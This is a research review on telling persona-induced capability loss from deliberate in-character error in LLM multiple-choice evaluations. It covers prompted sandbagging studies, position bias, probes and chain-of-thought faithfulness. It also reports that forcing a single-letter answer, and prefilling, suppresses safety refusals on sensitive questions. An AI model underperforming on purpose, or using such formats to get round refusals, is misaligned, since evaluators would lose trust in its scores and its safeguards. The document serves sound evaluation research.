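| Psychology | 57.6 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 25.1 | 34.3 |
| Economics | 49.2 | 30.0 | 46.7 | 16.8 | 24.7 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Physics | 33.8 | 26.8 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |
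| Law | 30.0 | 30.6 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| Psychology | 63.2 | 61.6 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 5.4 |
| Economics | 54.6 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | | | | | |
| Physics | 25.7 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| Law | 27.4 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 8.4 |
| Psychology | 62.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 | 49.1 | 3.0 |
| Economics | 52.2 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 3.0 |

Cacioli had decided to pursue the idea only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance when the model was told to underperform, and none did. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as at baseline on 61 to 89 percent of questions, depending on the subject.

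Llama did change its answers, but by moving towards the middle of the list. It chose E 31.8 percent of the time and F 26.1 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent each at baseline. On physics questions, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 32.7 points where E was right and lowered it by 22.7 points where A was right.

The struggling undergraduate is the closest of these prompts to the personas discussed so far, and it made very little difference. Accuracy fell in eight of the 12 combinations and rose in four. The average change was a loss of about a quarter of a point, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 7.8. With only about 167 questions in each combination, changes of a few points are probably noise. The school roles discussed earlier had a similarly small effect when the prompt only named them.

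Asking for the least likely option sharply lowered Qwen's and Phi's scores. In economics, Qwen got 2.4 percent right, or about 4 questions out of 167, while random guessing would get about 17. Both models could therefore avoid right answers when told exactly how, even though the general instruction to underperform had not made them do so.

This does not mean they knew all the answers they avoided. Suppose Qwen knew some of the physics answers and guessed on the rest. To score 33.8 percent at baseline, it would have to know about 26 percent of them. If it avoided all of those and guessed on the others, it would get about 7 percent right. It got 3 percent, which suggests it also avoided the right answer on questions it would normally get wrong, probably by picking an option that was clearly bad.

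### Picking a letter instead of an answer

The pilot always listed the options in the same order, so the question writers' arrangement could have influenced Llama's move towards E and F. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same models the same 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and with them moved along by one to nine places. Options that moved past the end of the list went back to the start.

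Only Llama followed the instruction to underperform closely enough for the main analysis. It chose E for 51.2 percent of the questions with the options in their original order, and for 49.9 percent after they were rearranged so that every letter stood for a different option. The shares for F and G hardly changed either. After the rearrangement, Llama got 72.1 percent of the questions right when the correct answer was E and 4.3 percent when it was A.

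The planned test gave a less clear result. Cacioli had predicted that Llama would choose the same letter in both versions of more than half of the questions, but it did so for only 37.3 percent. In another 19.7 percent, it chose the same option even though the option's letter had changed. The accuracy figures also suggest that the content of the options still had some effect on Llama's choices. Llama chose E about 50 percent of the time overall, so if it had picked letters regardless of content, it would have been right only about 50 percent of the time when the answer was E.

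A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), found a much stronger letter habit. It tried six ways of asking two Llama models to do badly on the same questions. One prompt told the models to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then avoid it. Llama-3-8B then chose option I 99.9 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 87.4 percent. Both models also always chose I when they received the format instructions without a question.

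Llama-3-8B scored 9.9 percent under this instruction, almost exactly chance, although it got 38.4 percent right when asked to answer honestly. An examiner who saw only the first score would conclude that the model had no knowledge of these subjects. A score near chance is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge unless the examiner also checks which letters it chose. Even if it chose each letter about equally often, that wouldn't prove a lack of knowledge, because the model could be guessing at random to suit its character.

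A model can strongly prefer one letter and still use its knowledge. When told simply to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E for about half of the questions, but it was more likely to be right on questions it had answered correctly at baseline.

Researchers can also look for odd patterns across questions, such as failing easy ones while passing hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which borrows its methods from human testing, takes a similar approach, using a statistic that measures how well a model's responses fit its overall score. The paper reports that the statistic detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed throughout. A religious persona that fails only science questions might therefore stand out, but a persona that lowers scores in every subject probably would not.

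None of the three studies by Cacioli used a large or recent model. Position bias, a preference for answers in certain positions, is generally weaker in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models the MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B but by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2.

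The gap also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding five examples that gave only the answers increased it to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, while asking the model to think step by step reduced it to 5.1. Models trained to reason at length before answering had almost no position bias. However, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese.

The models in this study were trying to answer correctly, so the results do not show what a current model would do when playing a weak character. A persona study with forced answers should therefore vary the order of the options and check how often the model picks each letter against the baseline. If the model picks one letter half of the time under the persona, the lower score is not a good measure of its knowledge or its picture of the character.

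### Ways to force an answer

The simplest way to force an answer is to tell the model to reply with one letter, but the model may reply with something else. Researchers can also look only at the first token of the reply. A token is the unit of text a model produces at each step, usually a word or part of a word. If the most likely first token is one of the answer letters, that letter counts as the answer.

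A third method compares only the model's probabilities for the option letters and takes the highest. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability to "I", as the start of "I can't answer that", and 5 percent to C, 3 percent to A and 1 percent each to B and D. If the model wrote a reply, it would most likely refuse, but this method ignores the 90 percent and records C. Because it never records a refusal, the method is useful for finding out which option the model might choose if it didn't refuse, but misleading as a description of what the model would do.

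Studies from 2024 found that the answer letter a model rated most probable often differed from the answer it wrote. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two on MMLU in *My Answer is C*. The letter and the written answer differed on 51.4 percent of the questions for Llama-2-7B and 10.2 percent for one version of Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B scored 41.0 percent on its written answers and 34.9 percent on its most probable letters.

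Refusals explained some of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B refused every question in the moral scenarios subject when it answered in writing, but the letter comparison still gave it a score. Examples in the prompt could also distort the result. When the prompt for opinion questions included an example ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B favoured C about 85 percent of the time in the letter comparison. The figure was 32 percent when the prompt gave no example and told the model to start with a letter.

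Some of the disagreement arose because the answer letter came after the first token. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, noticed that Llama-2 models began their replies with a space and that Gemma-7B usually began with "Answer:". Gemma scored 30.2 percent when judged by its first token and 50.8 percent on its written answers. Reading a later token helped a little, but the written answers were still more consistent when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors. For Mistral-7B, which usually started with a letter, the two methods were about equally consistent.

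The first token of a model's reply may not be an answer letter, and even a letter can be misread, because "A" might be the start of "A possible answer could be C". Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, reduced both problems by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They then compared the probabilities of the letters that could come next. This raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9 to 72.1 percent, but Qwen-2-7B's only from 68.9 to 69.1. Gemma's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so its low score had come mostly from how it started its replies.

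First-token scores are therefore risky in persona studies, because a persona often changes how a reply begins. A model playing an excited child might start with "Ooh, I know this one!" before giving the right answer. Scoring only the first token could make the child's way of talking look like a loss of knowledge. Prefilling the reply would reduce this risk, but it would also push the model to answer when it might otherwise refuse. Prefilling started as a way to get models to comply with requests they would normally turn down.

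### The answer format can stop refusals

An instruction to give only a letter can have the same effect. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested this with 3,668 questions on sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in two forms. The multiple-choice form asked for only a letter, while the open form left out the options and let the model answer in sentences.

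In the open form, Llama refused about 10 percent of the time and Qwen only about 1 percent. Llama refused some questions in most of its ten attempts at them. In the multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions they had refused in the open form.

When forced to choose, the models were about as accurate on the questions they had refused as on those they had always answered, so refusal didn't mean they lacked the answer. A persona study could make the same comparison to find out whether a model tends to decline the questions it would get wrong.

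Epifantsev and colleagues also checked which part of the prompt stopped the refusals, and found that listing the options was not enough without an instruction to give only a letter. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open form but got right in the multiple-choice form. When they listed the options without saying how to reply, there was about a 50 percent chance that the reply would begin with "I", as nearly all of Llama's refusals did. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5 percent, whether it was in the system prompt or the user prompt.

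The two refusal rates are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers searched the open-form replies for refusal phrases but checked only the first token of the multiple-choice replies. A reply with a letter at the start and a retraction after it would have counted as an answer. Such replies were probably rare, since the model was told to give only a letter, but checking only the first token had missed refusals in the 2024 studies.

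This experiment also used no personas, and the refusals were mostly about safety. A model that declines a chemistry question because it is playing a religious person might react differently to a forced-choice format. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that two models refused to rate offensive texts almost exclusively when they could answer in sentences. In the 2023 persona experiment, telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse barely narrowed the gaps in accuracy. Telling it to give only a letter might have worked better.

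A low refusal rate may also be a result of the answer format. If researchers tell a model to give only a letter and find no refusals, the persona may still cause many refusals in ordinary conversation. To measure how often a persona makes a model refuse, they need a format that allows refusals.

### What forced answers can recover

Forcing an answer is most useful on questions that the model has already refused. In the earlier example, the model refused 30 questions when given a persona, and the baseline got 12 of them right. If the model with the persona also gets 12 right when it has to choose, it was probably refusing questions it could answer correctly.

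Thirty questions are too few to confidently rule out guessing, however. With four options, a guesser would get 7.5 right on average and 12 or more about 5 percent of the time. If the model had refused 300 questions and got 120 right when forced to choose, guessing would not be a plausible explanation, because a guesser would get about 75 right with a standard deviation of 7.5.

If the persona got only about 75 of the 300 right, roughly the chance score, the result would be much harder to interpret. The model might be unable to answer, guessing in character or favouring one letter. A score of only 40, well below chance, would make it much more likely that the model was deliberately avoiding the right answers. Most results will probably fall between the baseline and chance, where in-character mistakes and lost ability can produce the same score.

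The baseline also has to answer in the same format. A model that must choose a letter straight away cannot write out its working, so it may do worse than usual even without a persona. On the coat question, it would have to get from 100 to 120 and then to 96 without writing down the steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used prompts and output constraints to stop 14 models from reasoning in writing before they answered, to measure how much they could do without it. Working without written reasoning is a different ability from the one most exams test.

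Making a model answer with only a letter can hide the problem that a persona study is meant to find. If a persona makes the model skip steps or calculate carelessly, the errors occur in its written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the persona could score as well as the baseline even though it does worse when the model is free to write. Hard questions can also hide the problem, because if neither the persona nor the baseline can solve them without written reasoning, both will score near chance and the gap between them will disappear.

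Researchers can instead let the model reason first and require a letter only at the end. The model can then work through the calculation, but it can also conclude that its character would refuse or get the question wrong.

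## Can the model's written reasoning show why it failed?

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text sometimes includes an explicit explanation of why the answer is wrong. Researchers can sort these texts into a few patterns and count how often each occurs with and without the persona. The counts are useful only if the text reflects what produced the answer, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether it does depends heavily on how hard the question is for the model.

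### Five patterns to look for

The examples in the table are all invented answers to the earlier question about the coat whose price rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent. The right answer is (A), 4 percent lower.

| Pattern | Example | Explanation it supports | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character can't do it | "We haven't done percentages, so I don't know this one." | Refusal | Strong if no option follows |
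| Right answer, then another | "120 minus 24 is 96, so it's 4 percent lower. But I'm only eight, so I'll say (B)." | In-character error | Strong |
| Plan to answer as the character | "A child would think the two changes cancel out. I'll choose (B)." | In-character error | Moderate |
| Ordinary slip | "Twenty percent of 120 is 16, so the price is 104. The answer is (C)." | Capability loss | Weak |
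| Stopping early | "It goes up 20 and down 20. The answer is (B)." | Capability loss | Very weak |

If the model writes that the character can't do the task but then picks an option, the statement may be part of the role-play, or it may reflect, in the character's voice, that the model can't work out the answer.

The best evidence of in-character error is a response in which the model reaches the right answer and then gives a different one, because this shows that it could solve the problem with the persona in place. The evidence is stronger if the model also writes a reason for the switch. Without one, the error may be accidental. For example, a model that writes "so it's 4 percent lower, which is (C)" may have matched its result to the wrong letter.

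A written plan to answer as the character shows that the model was attempting role-play, but not always whether it could have done better. For example, a model might write that a religious person wouldn't know some fact about chemistry, even though it would also get that fact wrong without the persona.

Ordinary slips in the written reasoning are weak evidence of why a model failed. Models also make them without a persona, and a model with one may fake a slip or make one because it started by imitating careless thinking. Reasoning that stops early is even harder to interpret. A model playing a child may have skipped steps it needed, written briefly because children do, or deliberately chosen the answer a child would give.

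The counts therefore need a baseline. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong without a persona, all because it slips or stops early. With the persona, it attempts every question and gets 58 wrong. In 33 of those it slips or stops early, in 15 it writes that it plans to answer in character, and in 10 it solves the problem correctly but then gives a wrong answer. Then 25 of the 28 extra errors show signs of role-play. If all 58 were slips and early stops, lost ability would be a more likely explanation, but the model could still be playing the role without saying so in its reasoning.

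Researchers can have a language model label written reasoning, but the results depend heavily on the instructions it is given. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted mistakes in models' reasoning and had a language model label how the replies handled them. Among replies that still reached the right answer, the share labelled as silently ignoring the mistake, rather than correcting it, ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent across four versions of the instructions. Two people who labelled 500 replies by hand agreed on 97.4 percent of them, so the categories were clear enough to humans.

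### Reasoning in the character's voice

A childish or uneducated voice can make reasoning look worse than it is. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The models had to think step by step without breaking character. Their reasoning was much easier to read when the persona had no formal education, and most complex when it had higher education.

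The labels often stayed the same even when the reasoning sounded very different. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between personas with different levels of education was 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.84 for Mistral-Medium, but only 0.52 for Qwen3-32B.

The models also switched between speaking as the persona and describing it from outside, which affects how coders can interpret the reasoning. "This person wouldn't know the answer" describes the character and suggests that the model is working out how to play it. "I don't know the answer" could be the character's line or a true report that the model is stuck.

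Some reasoning shows little sign of the role. *Thinking in Character* (2025), which proposes a training method for role-play, describes reasoning models drifting away from the vivid or emotional style a character calls for. In *Echoing* (2025), agents with assigned roles rarely mentioned those roles in their reasoning, which often seemed to justify decisions they had already made. So coders can't assume a persona had no effect just because the reasoning never mentions it. Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to reason in the voices of different personas revealed less of what it was doing.

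### When the text leaves out the cause

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give answers influenced by a bias in the prompt and justify them without mentioning the bias. Later studies have reported very different figures for how often models disclose such influences. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that when reasoning models used a hint, they revealed it only 1 to 20 percent of the time. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found that their reasoning was faithful in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. The figures aren't directly comparable, but even at the highest rate, the written reasoning was misleading in about one case in ten.

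A model can also write that a detail didn't affect its answer when it did. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, took murder mysteries stripped of gender, race and relationships and added such details back. Every model they tested sometimes wrote that a detail was irrelevant but changed its conclusion anyway. Hostile relationships had a much larger effect than race or gender, and the details affected the reasoning even when the conclusion stayed correct. A hostile relationship can be a motive for murder, so taking it into account isn't always a mistake, but the model's statement that it had ignored the detail was still wrong. A model playing a religious person could write that religion has no bearing on a chemistry question and still answer differently because of it.

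The model may also write its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut the reasoning off at different points and forced the model to choose an option. They also had another model judge whether the same partial text had reached an answer yet. If the forced answer matches the final one long before a reader could tell what it will be, the reasoning in between probably has little effect on the answer.

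This happened often on MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the two methods became better at predicting the final answer as the reasoning went on. A difference of 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.334 and 0.185, so some of its reasoning on the hard questions may also have come after it had decided on an answer.

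In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, but a probe of its hidden states could already predict the final answer with over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. Signs of doubt were more trustworthy, since second thoughts and changes of direction were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not high throughout.

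Most of the tests in the 2023 persona experiment came from MMLU. If a current reasoning model took them while playing a child, it might choose a wrong option immediately and then write matching childlike reasoning. Someone classifying the error from that reasoning could easily record it as an ordinary mistake.

### When the reasoning produces the answer

The best evidence that written reasoning can be taken at face value comes from multi-step arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and had them write out each step. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe recovered the final answer from its hidden states only 17.9 percent of the time. This rose to 100 percent as the model wrote out the steps. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

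Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to copy hidden states from one problem into another. Copying them into the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying them into the problem statement had little effect. The models were therefore working out the answer as they wrote. But when the smaller Llama-3.2-3B made a mistake, the correct value had often appeared in its hidden states a little earlier, so even a mistake that looks unintentional doesn't prove that the model never had the correct value.

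These problems were artificial, and the models had three worked examples to copy the format from. Jia and Mu's experiment covers a wider range of questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, based on 21,238 continuations.

| Test | Usual accuracy | Wrong answer after a planted mistake |
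|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (mostly knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mistakes differed in kind, which could have distorted the comparison. But when Jia and Mu planted wrong numbers in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 percent of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, so the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of mistake. Fewer mistakes led to wrong answers in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

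In a persona study, a bad step in the written reasoning is more likely to have caused a wrong answer on a hard problem than on an easy one. Models usually recover from planted mistakes on easy problems, so if a model gets an easy problem wrong after one bad step, that step may not be the real cause. A persona that keeps failing to recover on such problems may be acting. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice than planted ones.

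Text in the reasoning can also override a strong tendency. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 normally included a particular element in over 99 percent of their responses. When the researchers inserted hints against it into the reasoning, the Qwen models included it less than 15 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 between about 26 and 44 percent. So if a persona leads a model to write something false early in its reasoning, that text can affect an answer the model would normally get right.

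### Reasoning towards a conclusion that suits the persona

People sometimes reason towards the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A model with a persona may do something similar by favouring arguments that suit the persona. Coders could miss this because the model wouldn't have to plan a wrong answer or make an arithmetic mistake.

In Yang and colleagues' labelling experiment, a right-wing persona labelled a post "normal" and a left-wing persona labelled the same post "offensive", after each had reasoned in its own style. Political personas also agreed with one another less than most other groups, scoring 0.57 for Mistral-Medium and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B, though agreement was much higher for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.81. People disagree about what counts as offensive, so these differences could be a fair portrayal of different views rather than bad reasoning.

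*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which personas biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues varied traits such as political affiliation and gender, while Cho and colleagues varied occupation and goals. Pate and colleagues tested whether models do the same without a persona by repeating, with ten models, four experiments on political opinions that had originally involved 8,558 people in total. In one of the original experiments, people followed their party's position more closely after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation.

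The models did not reproduce the human pattern. No model's average responses correlated strongly with those of the human participants, and the highest correlation in any of the four experiments was 0.53. Many models also left too many questions unanswered for a fair comparison. If models don't reason this way by default, the persona is probably the cause when they do. However, a smaller test with demographic descriptions didn't produce the human pattern either, so a persona doesn't always have this effect.

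Motivated reasoning can only explain errors on questions where a wrong option suits the persona's identity. A persona who believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old has an obvious wrong answer to choose on a geology exam. A question about balancing a chemical equation has no such option, so motivated reasoning is a poor explanation for the religious persona's large drop in college chemistry scores in 2023.

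### Swapping the reasoning

A more direct test is to make the model continue, under one condition, reasoning it wrote under the other. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with hints instead of personas. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was given MMLU questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where (B) was wrong. On 40 questions, the hint made the model choose the hinted option at least 10 percentage points more often.

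For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning and had it finish the problem 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, even though the hint was no longer in the prompt.

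The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint. A persona could work in the same way, in which case a coder looking for one decisive sentence would not find one.

A swap test for personas would start with questions that the model gets right at the neutral baseline and wrong with the persona. Researchers would give the model its persona reasoning at the neutral baseline, and its neutral reasoning with the persona. Each time, the model would continue from that reasoning and choose an option.

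| Neutral model with the persona's reasoning | Persona with the neutral reasoning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The text carries the error |
| Right | Wrong | The persona changes the answer despite good reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either the text or the persona is enough to cause the error |
| Right | Right | The error needs both the persona and its text |

Swapping the written reasoning between a model with a persona and the neutral model can show where an error enters, but not always why. If the model with the persona is given correct reasoning and still chooses the wrong option, it is probably making the error in character. If the neutral model also answers wrongly when given the persona's reasoning, the error is in the text. This fits capability loss, but the model may also have written the mistake on purpose. If both swaps give right answers, the neutral model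 has recovered from bad reasoning that misled the model with the persona. The persona may have made the model check its work less, or the model may have left the mistake in as part of the role.

The borrowed text must not give away the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that when models had to answer problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, directly from another model's reasoning, they succeeded largely because the text already stated the answer. Models can also copy errors. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models were given another version's faulty reasoning for ten arithmetic problems they could solve unaided, and they repeated its wrong answer on all ten. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, found that clean reasoning restored the right answer in nearly all of 2,419 deliberate errors,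 but this is less impressive if the clean reasoning already contained the answer.

To reduce copying, researchers can cut off the borrowed text before the first result that identifies the option. They can also check which wrong option the neutral model chooses. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) counts matching wrong answers separately from different ones when it passes reasoning between models. If the neutral model chooses the same wrong answer as the persona much more often than chance, the error probably came from the borrowed text.

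Unfamiliar text can cause the opposite problem. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that a model would not have written at that point, the effects were small and unstable, and the model often ignored or overrode them. A neutral model might ignore or override childlike reasoning because it looks out of place. A line such as "I'm only eight" would also reveal the persona to the neutral model. Rewriting the reasoning in plain language while keeping every step would help with both problems, provided someone checks that the rewrite hasn't corrected any mistakes.

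No published study seems to have used a swap to find out why a persona lowers a score. The closest method is *Persona Switch* (2026), which generates each step of an answer twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a role-play prompt, then adds one of the two versions to a shared text. The method aims to improve accuracy, so it combines the two kinds of reasoning without testing which causes errors.

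### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers have used truncation since at least 2023, when Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes this as a causal approach, because researchers change the reasoning to see what happens to the answer.

The test would work with a persona as it did in Boppana and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would keep the persona in the prompt, stop the reasoning at several points, and require the model to answer with a letter each time. Suppose a model playing a child gives these forced answers to the coat question.

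| Reasoning the model has written | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | D | D |
| Half | B | A | C |
| All | B | B | C |

In the first case, the model has chosen (B) before it starts, so the childlike working probably only justifies the choice. In the second, it finds the right answer halfway through and then drops it, which is evidence of in-character error, especially if the same thing happens on many questions. In the third, it moves from one wrong answer to another, as it might if its reasoning were causing the mistakes. One set of answers would be too noisy to rely on, so each cut would need many repeats and a comparison with the baseline.

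An early wrong answer could also mean that the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Forcing the baseline to answer before any reasoning helps to check this. If the baseline already chooses (A) and the persona chooses (B), the persona has changed the answer before any written reasoning could go wrong.

Asking for a letter may also make the model drop the persona, much as an instruction to answer with only a letter stopped refusals in the experiment on sensitive questions. Researchers could check for this by comparing the forced answer after the full reasoning with the answer the model gives without interruption. As with swapping, no published study seems to have used truncation to explain a persona's lower score.

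### Comparing the length

Length is the easiest feature of the reasoning to measure, and a persona that makes a model skip steps should shorten it, but other text in the prompt can shorten it too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a long, unrelated input shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12.4 percent and the reasoning after it, where the models check that answer, by 36.1 percent. Placing the problem in a longer conversation had a similar but smaller effect.

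A persona study should therefore measure the two parts separately and include a control prompt of the same length with no persona. If the persona shortens the first part more than the control does, the model may be leaving out steps it needs. If only the second part shrinks, the model may be missing mistakes it would normally catch. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, because on easy questions the model may already have its answer before it writes anything. The result would point towards capability loss only if the responses with the shortest reasoning were also the wrong ones, on questions where the baseline needs written steps to answer correctly.

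## Does the model hold the right answer inside while giving a wrong one?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer, and a model that replies with a single letter writes no reasoning. Researchers can look for the right answer in the model's hidden states instead. If a model playing a religious person gets a chemistry question wrong but its hidden states still single out the correct option, the persona probably hasn't stopped the model from recognising that option. Several experiments have found this pattern. However, models without a persona also fail to use information they hold, so a right answer in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model made the error in character.

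### How researchers train and test a probe

To train a probe on exam questions, researchers would go through the following steps.

1. They pair each question with each of its options and use the answer key to label every pair as correct or incorrect.
2. They run each pair through the model and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, often the last word of the option. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
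3. They fit one weight for each of those numbers, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for correct pairs and low for incorrect ones.
4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that works best on a separate set of questions.
5. They test the finished probe on questions it has never seen, preferably from subjects that were not in its training data.

The most common type of probe is a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

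p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. On a four-option question, the probe's answer is the option with the highest p.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The probe is trained on labels from the answer key, so it will pick up any pattern in the hidden states that goes with correct answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the model may not use that pattern. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read.

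### Two answers in one small model

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give a simple picture of how a model could hold a right answer while giving a wrong one. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was tiny and its data were artificial. They trained a four-layer network from scratch on equations by invented speakers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, the right answer for 3 and 2 would be 5 and the wrong one 1. Some speakers mostly used the true meanings, some mostly used the false ones, and others varied by operator.

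The researchers then gave the network equations in which four of the speakers used an operator it had never seen them use. They trained one probe to predict the true result from the hidden state at the equals sign, another to predict the false result, and control probes to predict the result of an unrelated operation. The table shows each probe's accuracy in percent.

| Speaker | True result | Control | False result | Control |
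|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untruthful | 92.7 | 47.8 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Mixed (first) | 91.9 | 45.4 | 94.7 | 25.0 |
| Mixed (second) | 97.8 | 45.3 | 90.8 | 25.0 |
| Truthful | 100 | 46.3 | 79.3 | 23.9 |

The hidden states contained both results, regardless of who was speaking. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both and then selects the one that fits the speaker.

The probes may have found both results only because of how the training data were made. Every speaker occasionally used the other meaning of an operator, so the network had to give both results some probability to predict the equations well. The probes read the last layer, from which the network computes those probabilities. Joshi and colleagues also note that the two results were equally easy to compute and that a special token identified the speaker. Neither is true when a large model plays a religious person taking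 a chemistry exam.

### Could the probe be solving the problem?

The main objection to probes is that they may compute the answer themselves. The hidden states contain information about the question, so a probe trained on enough addition problems might learn to add the two numbers. Its success would then show only that the hidden states encode the question.

The control probes in the 2023 experiment partly address this. If a probe could easily calculate results from the two numbers, it should have done well on the unrelated operation too. But that operation may have been harder to learn.

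In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested the objection more directly. They used 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the small model Gemma 2 2B got about half of them wrong. In the last few layers, several kinds of probe predicted the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 percent of the time. A probe that could read only the model's own answer would have been right about half the time.

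At layer 5, probes could already read each digit of the two numbers 88 to 100 percent of the time, but they could read the sum only in much deeper layers. Probes that did the addition themselves should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available, so Sun and colleagues doubt that the probes did the arithmetic. They also doubt that the model held a clean copy of the right answer, and think the probes probably refined partial, noisy information about it. The test isn't conclusive, because deeper layers might arrange the digits in a way that makes them easier for a probe to add.

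A probe can also succeed because wrong answers sound less plausible than right ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to tell whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The AUC was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The premises mattered more when the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped. The AUC was then 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. A persona study could run a similar check by giving the model the options without the question.

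These objections matter most when researchers claim that a model given a persona still holds the right answer. A probe that computes the answer itself could still produce it even if the persona had ruined the model's own reasoning.

### Fifteen historical characters

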